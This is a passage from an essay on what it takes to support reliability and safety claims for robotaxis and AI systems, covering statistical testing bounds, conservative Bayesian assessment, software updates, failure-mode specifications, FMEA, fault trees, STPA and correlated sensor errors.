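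Published claims about the most capable AI models have the same weakness. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a developer's summary stating that, according to the developer's own evaluation, a model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure". Careful and careless developers could both publish that summary, so to assess it a reader would need to know what the evaluation covered, how the developer ran and scored it, and how qualified the raters were. The paper says readers typically get a vague account of the method instead, with only internal testers and no independent access.

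The claim would be better evidence if making it were expensive for companies whose systems are unsafe. A company might promise to pay passengers for every failure, or a regulator might fine companies for false claims. But a court can't enforce a payment for every "failure", or decide that a claim was false, until someone has defined the term. So the measures that would make a reliability claim more trustworthy also tend to make it less vague. A vague claim can still be some evidence of safety when it comes from a company whose earlier vague claims turned out well, although most of that evidence comes from the company's record.

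### Is a claim of safety meaningless without a specification?

On the four premises, a vague claim has a meaning but is weak evidence. David Manheim, a researcher who writes on risk and AI policy, goes further in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, arguing that checking a machine learning model for safety is meaningless without a standard for what would be unsafe.

Manheim begins with how engineers verify that a product meets its requirements, which presupposes that it has requirements and could fail to meet them. A manufacturer might rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range. Engineers can test each of these, and the rod passes or fails for a given use. Language models have no such ratings. Their uses are open-ended, and people keep finding new classes of failure. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, covers many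 known failure modes, but there is no agreed standard to measure them against. Manheim concludes that a model isn't even "partly safe" until a standard exists, and that a developer who releases a model without saying what it can safely do has released an unsafe one.

Several readers objected. One imagined identical rods in identical cars, one in a world with a safety standard for rods and the other in a world without, and argued that the cars are equally safe. The reader granted that using the rod without a standard would be foolish, but because of what the builder knows, not because the rod is different. Another pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a bear is safe to be near, although no standard defines a safe grizzly bear. A third argued that modern software engineers have largely replaced requirements with descriptions of how people will use a product, and that standards have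 not stopped other industries from drifting into failure. Manheim replied that such descriptions usually supplement requirements, and that a standard can be necessary without being sufficient.

The objection most directly about evidence concerns GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tried to get it to do dangerous things and failed. A reader argued that the easier it was to make the model dangerous, the more likely the testers were to succeed, so their failure was Bayesian evidence that making it dangerous was hard. This argument is correct, and it requires only that the testers can recognise a dangerous act, not that they have a list of failure modes. With invented figures again, suppose the testers would get dangerous behaviour from 60% of unsafe models and would wrongly report it in 5% of safe ones. A clean result is then about 2.4 times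 as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and it raises the probability of safety from 20% to 37%. This increase is much larger than the one from the vague claim, because an unsafe model has a good chance of failing the test.

In his replies, Manheim conceded that some things are safe, and others unsafe, whether or not anyone knows it. He called red-teaming a great idea, and said that an informal but concrete notion of what would be unsafe is enough to make a claim of safety coherent. He suggested a narrower thesis, that nobody can claim a system is safe in some specific way if nobody can say what being unsafe in that way would involve. He objected to people who call a model safe when they mean only that nobody has convinced them it will hurt anyone.

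The narrower thesis seems right, and it doesn't require a complete specification. "It doesn't drive into people" would be specific enough to start with. Engineers who write safety cases use very general claims on purpose. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation" in approved business settings, and describes such a claim as a placeholder for more specific subclaims. A robotaxi company could use "reliable" in the same way, as long as it also supplied the more specific claims.

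### Does a limit on all failures limit the dangerous ones?

The best argument for doing without a list of failure modes is that a limit on the total failure rate also limits the rate of each failure mode. If the robotaxi fails in any way on at most one trip in 10,000, it can't run somebody over on more than one trip in 10,000, because running somebody over is a way of failing. The total failure rate is λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …, with one term for each failure mode. No term can be negative, so no term can exceed λ.

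A limit of this kind has an advantage over a list of known failure modes, because a limit on the total also covers the ones nobody has named. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an essay on the risks of depending on AI, points out that a technique that deals with every named failure mode may still miss an unnamed one.

The reasoning is valid, but at 99.99% the limit is much too loose. With 20-minute trips, one failure in 10,000 trips is about 3 failures in 10,000 hours. Suppose we accept at most one death in 10 million hours of driving, the sort of limit that vehicle rules set. In that time, the robotaxi could fail 3,000 times and still be 99.99% reliable. To conclude that it is safe, we would also have to know that at most one failure in 3,000 is fatal (assuming one death per fatal failure). The car would kill ten times as many people as the rules allow if one failure in 300 were fatal,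 but a tenth as many if one in 30,000 were.

We can't infer this fraction from the 99.99% figure, and it depends a great deal on what the company counts as a failure. If the company counts every late pick-up and needless stop, deaths could easily make up fewer than one in 3,000 failures. If it counts only collisions, a car with the same 99.99% is far more dangerous. Counting more kinds of events as failures makes the percentage harder to achieve but much more reassuring.

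The objection does succeed if two conditions hold. First, "failure" must cover every harmful event, including those in which nothing breaks. A count of reported faults would have missed the Tempe crash, because Uber's system reported none. Second, the total failure rate must already be below the limit, so that the car would be acceptable even if every failure were fatal. For 20-minute trips, this means at most one failure in 30 million trips, or a reliability of about 99.999997%. A company that could show this would meet the limit on deaths without having to break the figure down by failure mode.

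The second condition is much easier to meet if the system can't do serious harm. Suppose that the worst a slow delivery robot can do is bruise an ankle, and that we would tolerate one bruise in 1,000 hours. If the robot fails three times in 10,000 hours, it is well within that limit even if all three failures were bruises, so we don't need to know whether some were only late parcels. But someone does need to have checked that a bruise is the worst that can happen, for instance that the robot can't tip a cyclist into traffic.

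Some engineers do aim for total failure rates low enough for road vehicles. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports an interview with a practitioner in driver-assistance systems who works toward 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. That rate is a tenth of the limit in the example, so a car that met the target would pass even if every failure killed someone, provided again that "failure" covered every harmful event. But it is only a target. One car driving around the clock would need more than 11,000 years to cover 100 million hours, and the practitioner thought that methods for assuring such systems lag two to four steps behind their deployment.

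## How much testing does a precise reliability claim need?

Driving 100 million hours without a failure would not be enough to show that a car meets the practitioner's target of one failure in 100 million hours. A car that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of driving that long without a failure, and a car that fails twice as often has a 14% chance.

To find out how much driving is enough, assume a constant failure rate again, so that the chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λT). Testers conventionally accept a 5% risk that luck will fool them, so they set e^(−λT) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λT = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. After *T* hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

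λ ≤ 3 / T

A tester who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6, and one who wants 99.99% has to replace it with 9.2.

For a limit of one fatal event in 10 million hours, *T* has to be 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night covers 8.76 million hours a year, so it would need about 3.4 years. If one fatal event happens during the test, the total rises to about 47 million hours. A company that claims to complete 99.99% of its trips needs only 30,000 trips without a failure. At 20 minutes a trip, that is 10,000 hours of driving, which the same fleet could finish in 10 hours. The fatality limit, which is the figure that matters for safety, therefore takes 3,000 times as much driving to test as the advertised completion rate.

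The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 3/*T*, a clean record would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the car is 95% likely to be below the limit, because that also depends on how likely it was before the test. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that only 20% of cars are safe. If the safe cars have a fatality rate one tenth of the limit and the unsafe ones have a rate just above it, then after 30 million clean hours the probability that the car is safe is about 79%.

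A car that kills half as often as the limit allows would also probably fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a fatal event.

### Aircraft software and road deaths

Engineers worked through this problem for aircraft long before robotaxis existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the fact that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, and it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. It has a failure rate only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and some of them trigger a fault.

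Butler and Finelli then take a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take over a million years on average to appear if testers ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

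Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by calculating how likely a system that has not yet failed is to keep running without failure. If we start with no opinion about the failure rate and treat every rate as equally likely, then after *T* hours without failure, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is T/(T + t). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year. To be 95% sure that a fleet will get through its next 10 million hours without a fatal event, we would need it to have already run for 190 million hours without one.

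Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at its highest safety level, even though the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

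The standard reference for cars is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate was no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the zero-failure bound again (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. At 20 mph, the limit of one fatal event in 10 million hours is about twice as strict and requires 600 million miles.

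The 275 million figure is the cheapest case, because it assumes a perfect record and asks only for parity. Showing that cars are *better* than people takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ the car's true rate, the number of miles needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of declaring a car better when it isn't. The 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of passing. Because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate than large ones. If the cars really are 20% better, it takes about 11 billion miles, or 5 billion if the tester accepts a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. If they are 5% better, it takes 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 nearly 10,000 years to drive.

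Kalra and Paddock point out that even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human death rate were known and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car could beat the 1994 rate but not the 2013 one.

Less serious events are much easier to count. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a match with that rate, and 161 million would show a 20% improvement. The table compares the cases, assuming a speed of 20 mph and no relevant events during the test.

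| Claim, at 95% confidence | Driving needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% of 20-minute trips succeed | 10,000 hours | 10 hours |
| No more injuries than human drivers | 195,000 hours | 8 days |
| At most one fatal event in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3.4 years |
| At most one failure in 10 billion hours (the aircraft requirement) | 30 billion hours | 3,400 years |

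Reliability is easier to test for cars than for aircraft software, because the target is a thousand times looser and a company can put thousands of cars on the road. A fleet of 10,000 could cover 30 million hours in about four months. But the test would take place among the public, and if the cars were ten times as dangerous as the limit, we would expect 30 fatal events unless somebody stopped it early.

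### Giving credit for what engineers already know

All these calculations ignore what the car's engineers usually know about it before it reaches a public road. Bayes' rule can take that knowledge into account, but it needs a *prior*, which here means a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has one, so analysts tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. When the record contains few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the answer.

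*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted it from the nuclear industry to cars, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it. The assessor states only three things:

- an engineering goal, ε, which in their example is a fatality rate 100 times lower than the human one, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile;
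- the probability, θ, that the car already meets this goal before road testing starts, say 90%;
- a floor below which the rate can't go, say 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. Zhao and colleagues first prove that any prior that fits can be replaced by one with all its probability at three points. They then prove that some two-point prior always gives a lower final confidence than the three-point one. Finally, they place the two points where they make the final confidence as low as the assessor's statements allow.

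For a record with no deaths, the worst positions are easy to understand. The 90% sits exactly at ε, because a still better car would gain more credit from a clean record. The other 10% sits just above *p*, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, because a car only slightly too dangerous is the hardest bad car to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the rate is below *p* are

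θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

For a claim of parity with human drivers, *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The assessor starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and needs 95%, or 19 to 1. The driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts at about 50% needs roughly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

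The first assessor needs 69 million miles of testing instead of 275 million to reach 95% confidence, but was already 90% sure before the car had driven a mile. An assessor who began at 95% wouldn't need to test it at all. The argument therefore depends on what justifies the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on a simple safety subsystem, perhaps one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it contains no machine learning. They would also look at how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They admit that nobody yet knows how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars.

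I think that is the right concern. To defend the 90% figure, an engineer has to know which dangerous failures the subsystem catches and why. This knowledge of failure modes takes the place of the missing 200 million miles of testing.

The reduction in required miles also disappears after a single death. With the same formula and the same 90% prior, one death raises the requirement for parity from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million for the zero-failure method adjusted for one death. The requirement rises so much because the worst prior changes. It now places its 90% at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, and a car that good would almost never kill anyone, so the death is very strong evidence for the other 10%. A company that wants to call the death bad luck and carry on testing could reasonably object that no real car is anywhere near the floor, but it would then need evidence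 for a higher one.

These three beliefs never support a claim that the car is better than ε, however long it drives, because the 90% may all be exactly at ε. The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that if an assessor takes the worst prior for "how confident can I be that the rate is below *p*?" and reuses it to estimate the average failure rate, the estimate is too optimistic.

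The method is most practical for looser targets. If a farm vehicle in a fenced field has a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, the confident assessor needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure.

### When the assumptions fail

Both methods assume that future driving will resemble the test. But a car's failure rate can change with its operational profile. Suppose a robotaxi has 0.5 fatal events per 10 million hours on dry roads and 20 on snow. If 1% of its driving in a city is on snow, the average is about 0.7, which is within the limit of one, but in a city where 10% is on snow, the average rises to about 2.5.

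A long record can also provide very little evidence about rare conditions. If the fleet drove 30 million hours without a fatal event, but only 1% of those hours were on snow, it has driven just 300,000 hours on snow. The zero-failure bound for snow is then one fatal event in 100,000 hours, 100 times looser than the bound for all 30 million hours.

The second assumption is that failures are independent. Zhao and colleagues defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases and leave correlated failures to future work. The approximation can be very inaccurate when one event affects a whole fleet. Suppose an ice storm hits the city about once in ten years and causes 50 fatal events across the fleet of 1,000. The fleet's long-run rate of fatal events is then nearly six times the limit, yet it has about a 71% chance of finishing its 3.4-year test before a storm arrives. If fatal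 events happened independently at the same average rate, the chance of finishing the test without one would be less than one in 10 million.

Adding cars doesn't help with this. A fleet of 30,000 would reach 30 million hours in six weeks and might never see winter.

The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles from 3/*T* to 6/*T*. Less serious events are easier to miss than deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes involving human drivers go unreported. A self-driving car whose sensors log every minor collision may therefore look less safe than human drivers even when it is safer. If a safety driver is on board, a clean record reflects the performance of both the car and the driver, so the company has to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

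Failures are hardest to notice in a component such as a pedestrian detector. Butler and Finelli observe that a tester has to decide whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate the cost of this checking in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They used German fatality figures, required cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, and allowed perception errors to account for half of the total risk. Even on their most favourable assumptions, people would have to label 1.5 trillion images, at a cost of about €1.16 trillion, or a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. They acknowledge that many of their assumptions are guesses, but the cost would still be far too high if it were 100 times lower. Redundant detectors could reduce it, but only to the extent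 that they fail independently.

### What an update does to the record

The remaining assumption is that the software stays the same, but robotaxi companies update theirs often. The strictest response is to count hours from zero after every update. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night covers about 720,000 hours in a month, so a company that updates monthly could never show a rate better than one fatal event in 240,000 hours. The most lenient response is to add up all the miles as if one car had driven them, which assumes that no update made the car more dangerous.

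Zhao and colleagues work out the cases between the two. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the confident assessor to claim parity with human drivers. When the company releases version B, the assessor states one more belief, φ, the probability that B is no more dangerous than A. The method again uses the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. If φ is 100%, all of A's miles count for B and no further driving is necessary. At 99%, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than A needed.

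The last result arises because the assessor had a 90% prior that A met the engineering goal but has nothing as strong for B, only an 80% chance that B is no worse than A. An assessor who could defend the same 90% prior for B directly would do better to start again with 69 million miles. With only 10% prior confidence in A, an assessor would need φ above 90% for A's record to count at all under this method.

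Past a certain point, more clean miles in A increase the number that B has to drive. As A's clean miles accumulate, they increasingly favour the possibility that A is extraordinarily safe. If the assessor has any doubt about B, the worst prior assigns that doubt to the case where A is extraordinarily safe and B is bad. This effect is an artefact of extreme caution, but it is sensible to think that an excellent old version leaves a lot of room for a new one to be worse.

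Even with the 1% doubt, driving the required 19 million miles would take a fleet of 1,000 cars about three months, if each car drove ten hours a day at 20 mph (about 6 million miles a month in total). A company that updates every month will have replaced version B before it finishes testing it. To raise φ instead, Zhao and colleagues suggest accelerated testing in simulation before each release, libraries of regression tests (which rerun old situations to check that nothing has got worse), and limits on what the learned components may learn. The same calculation applies to a car that moves to a new city, with φ as the probability that the new roads are no more dangerous for it.

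Software usually improves as engineers fix its faults, but using that trend to predict reliability can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a small program, reducing its failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

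A trend has a more basic weakness for cars. Even if most updates help, it can't show that the latest one, which is the one that matters, wasn't a mistake. Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of drivers taking over from its cars. The forecasts looked useful for planning tests, but the team warns against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

### What testing can show without a list of failure modes

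Black-box testing needs a definition of the event it counts, but it also covers failure modes that nobody has named, as a limit on the total failure rate does. If a fleet drives 30 million hours without killing anyone, on unchanged software and in the conditions where it will be used, that is good evidence that its rate of fatal events is within the limit, whatever could cause them.

Such testing is weak because it provides evidence about deaths so late. Before a launch, a company can realistically show a low rate of failed trips and perhaps of injuries. To estimate deaths from injuries, it has to assume a ratio between them, and it can't choose the right one without knowing how its cars fail. For human drivers in 2013, there were about 70 reported injuries for every death. An ADS might avoid nearly all the low-speed bumps that injure people but still, very occasionally, fail to see a stationary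 lorry at motorway speed. Its injury record would then look excellent, and the human ratio would badly underestimate its deaths.

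## What would a specification of failure modes have to contain?

To estimate deaths from injuries, a company has to know how its cars fail. A list of names such as "missed pedestrian" isn't enough, because the company also has to work out how much harm each failure mode does. Suppose the robotaxi's engineers are worried about people in dark clothing on unlit roads. A useful entry would have eight fields:

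- Failure mode: the camera software reports nobody for at least half a second while a person is in the car's path and within 40 metres.
- Cause or triggering condition: dark clothing on an unlit road.
- Hazard: the car drives on towards the person.
- Severity: death or serious injury, at 50 km/h.
- Rate, with its uncertainty: 10 misses in 20,000 staged encounters, or one in 2,000, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 4,200 to one in 1,100.
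- Detection: the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, reports an object where the camera software reports none.
- Fallback: the car brakes for the object without waiting for a label.
- Evidence for each of these: test logs, the software version, and a count of how often the lidar caught what the camera missed.

With one more number, how often the situation arises, the entry gives a rate of harm. Suppose the car meets such a person once in 1,000 hours, the lidar overlooks one in 100 of the people whom the camera missed, and half of the remaining cases end in a death. The rate of fatal events is then

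1/1,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 400 million hours

This uses up 2.5% of a limit of one fatal event in 10 million hours. Without the lidar, the rate would be one in 4 million hours, and this failure mode alone would exceed the limit.

Published templates tend to leave out some of these fields. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) has a template that records the trigger, effects and mitigations, and combines severity and frequency into a single code. It has no field for how the system would detect the failure, or for the evidence. Pan and colleagues' table for AI models and agents includes detection signals and controls, but no severity or rate.

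European guidance comes closer. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, advise manufacturers on the documents that an approval authority will want to see. These should include a justified list of fault conditions, the car's behaviour in each, the consequences, the car's fallback strategy and the uncertainty of the safety results. The guidance comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is voluntary.

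### Broken parts and functional insufficiencies

The cause field has to cover two different things. A cracked lens or a dead memory chip is a fault, because the part no longer does what its specification requires. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended. But a camera in perfect order can still miss somebody in dark clothing. A separate standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers such cases. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.)

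ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and divides it into two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in the specification, such as leaving out an uncommon road sign. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. Either can stay harmless for years until a *triggering condition* activates it. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever led to it, perhaps the angle of the sign on a bend.

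Faults and functional insufficiencies have different kinds of rate. A memory chip fails in one car at an unpredictable time, and a mechanic can replace it. A functional insufficiency is usually present in every car with the same design, so a replacement car would brake at the same sign. How often it causes trouble therefore depends on the operational profile.

Harm may also require several insufficiencies at once. ISO describes a driver-assistance system that sometimes steers wrongly and has a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. An accident requires an inattentive driver, a condition that makes the steering go wrong, and a condition that stops the camera from detecting the inattention in time. An engineer who wrote an entry for the steering alone would have to guess whether the driver would correct it. ISO therefore asks engineers to also consider foreseeable misuse,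 such as a driver falling asleep.

ISO concedes that one could call functional insufficiencies systematic faults, meaning design mistakes that affect every copy. The distinction is still useful because engineers can look for broken parts by checking each part, but they have to look for functional insufficiencies by considering the situations the car might meet. They can list a "potential" triggering condition before anyone has established that it leads to dangerous behaviour.

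### Three ways to find failure modes

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail and trace the effect on the whole vehicle. For the robotaxi's camera, they would consider a dirty lens, a dead sensor and a frozen image. FMEA is good at finding failures like the frozen image, which would still show an empty road after somebody had stepped into it. An engineer who began by imagining accidents might never think of this failure.

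FMEA usually examines components one at a time, so it tends to miss dangerous combinations. It is also poorly suited to accidents in which every component works. The Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded as expected, so an engineer listing ways the legs could fail would have had little reason to include the signal they generated.

Khlaaf's stronger objection is that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and have known functions and measured failure rates. Software fails because of its design, and nobody has comparable failure rates for a learned model. Pan and colleagues nevertheless adapt FMEA to AI and list twelve failure modes, including unsupported statements, unsafe actions and corrupted memory. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Khlaaf's point about random failures counts mainly against the numbers in a traditional FMEA.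 Pan and colleagues leave out those numbers and keep what is essentially a disciplined checklist. They also include failures of whole systems, such as AI agents losing information as they pass work to each other, which a component-by-component analysis would miss.

*Fault tree analysis* works backwards from an accident. Engineers write "car hits pedestrian" at the top of a diagram and ask what would have to happen first. The car hits the pedestrian if it doesn't brake in time *and* she doesn't get out of the way. It doesn't brake in time if both sensors miss her, *or* the planning software ignores her, *or* the brakes fail. The engineers can then put probabilities into the tree, adding those joined by "or" if the events are rare and multiplying those joined by "and" if the events are independent.

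A fault tree shows the combinations of failures that FMEA tends to miss, but only for an accident that somebody has put at the top of the tree. Thomas writes in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, software errors and harmful interactions between components. An engineer could add a flawed requirement to the tree, but the method does little to help her identify one, and she would have no probability to assign to it.

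*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Leveson introduces in *STPA Handbook*, is meant to cover component interaction accidents, such as the Mars lander's, as well as component failures. Thomas (2020) sets out the steps in *STPA Introduction*. Engineers define what they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, from the remote operator down to the brakes. They then look for unsafe control actions and work out what could cause each one.

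Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a control action can be hazardous, and all four apply to the robotaxi's brakes. The software might not brake for a person in the road. It might brake hard when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. It might brake too late. Or it might brake in time but release the brakes too soon because a passing cyclist has briefly hidden the person.

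The engineers then ask why the software would do each of these things. Thomas points out that accidents often happen when a controller's model of the thing it controls is wrong. In the cyclist example, the software has dropped the hidden person from its map of the road, although neither the camera nor the brakes have failed. They can ask the same question about people. A remote operator looking at a delayed image might tell the car to go while somebody is crossing.

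The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find, and more. This claim comes from the method's own advocates, and it seems unlikely to be true of every analysis, because the results depend on who takes part. A team could overlook the frozen image with STPA as easily as with any other method. STPA also doesn't supply rates, so the engineers still need tests or a fault tree for that field. Using more than one of the three methods makes sense because each starts from a different place.

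### Five ways to get a pedestrian wrong

The table gives shortened entries for the robotaxi's pedestrian detection, with invented figures. Each of the first four rates comes from 20,000 staged encounters under the condition in its row, and the last comes from 1,000 hours of ordinary driving.

| Failure mode | Triggering condition | Hazard and severity | Rate (95% interval) | How the car could notice | Fallback |
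|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Dark clothing, unlit road | Car drives on; death or serious injury | 1 in 2,000 (1 in 4,200 to 1 in 1,100) | Lidar reports an object | Brake for any object in the path |
| Detected half a second late | Person steps out from behind a van | Car can't stop in time; injury or death | 1 in 500 (1 in 700 to 1 in 370) | Only afterwards, from the logs | Drive slowly past parked vans |
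| Misclassified | Person pushing a bicycle | Wrong prediction of her path; anything from no harm to death | 1 in 200 (1 in 250 to 1 in 160) | Label keeps changing | Allow for every plausible label |
| Located a metre off | Steep hill | Car passes too close; injury or death | 1 in 1,000 (1 in 1,600 to 1 in 650) | Camera and lidar disagree | Leave more room, then stop |
| Falsely detected | Life-size photograph on a bus shelter | Needless hard braking; usually minor | 1 in 200 hours (1 in 620 to 1 in 86) | Lidar finds nobody in the road | Brake gently until a second sensor confirms |

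False detections need a different unit. They happen when nobody is there, so testers have no encounters to count and must measure the rate per hour or per mile. A single "detection accuracy" figure would mix the two units.

Detecting a person half a second late can cause a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, brakes at 7 m/s², and would have stopped just short of her without the delay. With the delay, it travels another 6.9 metres before braking and hits her at about 35 km/h. An engineer who recorded only whether the software eventually detected her would count this as a success.

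A camera knocked out of line by a car wash could also produce a wrong location. The misaligned camera is a fault, whereas the hill exposes a functional insufficiency, so the engineers should give each cause a separate entry and rate. They also need a rule for events that fit several rows. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software recognised the danger late, partly because it had repeatedly misclassified the woman. If the engineers counted such an event under both misclassification and late recognition, then added the rates, they would count the harm twice.

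The rows also affect one another. If the robotaxi waits for a second sensor before braking hard, it will brake for fewer photographs but also brake later for real people, which was the problem with Uber's one-second delay. Gottschalk and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a group of detectors. If one detector's report is enough to make the car brake, the car misses fewer people but brakes for more phantoms, and engineers can adjust the balance by choosing how many detectors must agree. The rates in the table should therefore all come from the same setting, because the car can't combine the miss rate of one setting with the false-alarm rate of another.

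### What the list saves in testing

A specification can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects the person. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. By the 3/*T* bound, testers need 3 million encounters without a joint miss to show this rate by testing the pair directly, but only 3,000 encounters without a miss by each sensor to show that each has a rate of one in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues add that each test should be a little stricter, because two tests give two chances for a sensor to pass by luck. At 95% confidence overall, this raises the 3,000 to about 3,700.

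Ciuffo and colleagues include this reasoning among the methods an approval authority could accept. A manufacturer can split the permitted risk into parts and validate each separately, on two conditions. The dangerous behaviour must occur only when all the individual insufficiencies occur at the same time, and the system's design must give reason to think the insufficiencies are to some degree statistically independent. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend backing up the numbers with qualitative arguments. They also warn against simply adding up residual risks, because those that remain after the standard tests tend to come from unusual conditions.

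Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose that 1% of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both sensors miss the same person, such as heavy spray from a lorry. If *c* is this shared fraction and *p* is the rate for one sensor, the joint rate is approximately

c × p + p² = 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.001² = 11 in a million

This is eleven times worse than the rate for independent sensors, although 99% of the misses still have nothing to do with each other.

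In experiments with neural networks, Gottschalk and colleagues found far more overlap than 1%. They trained pairs of simple networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to recognise small photographs of animals and machines. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the networks always fail together. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing a network's architecture or starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation most, but for the letters only from 0.71 to about 0.58.

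The correlation is *c* in the formula. With a correlation of 0.57 and one miss in 1,000 per detector, a second detector would catch fewer than half of the first one's misses. The errors were also most strongly correlated on the images where the networks were most certain of their answers, which is a problem for a car that relies on disagreement between detectors as a warning. The networks were small and got between 9% and 34% of the images wrong, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Showing the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits reduced the correlation more, but not enough to treat the failures as independent.

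Measuring independence instead of assuming it takes as many encounters as testing the pair directly. If the sensors are independent, the lidar misses only one in 1,000 of the people whom the camera misses. To confirm that, testers need 3,000 camera misses with the lidar catching every one. The camera misses one person in 1,000 encounters, so this takes 3 million encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a general formula for correlation.

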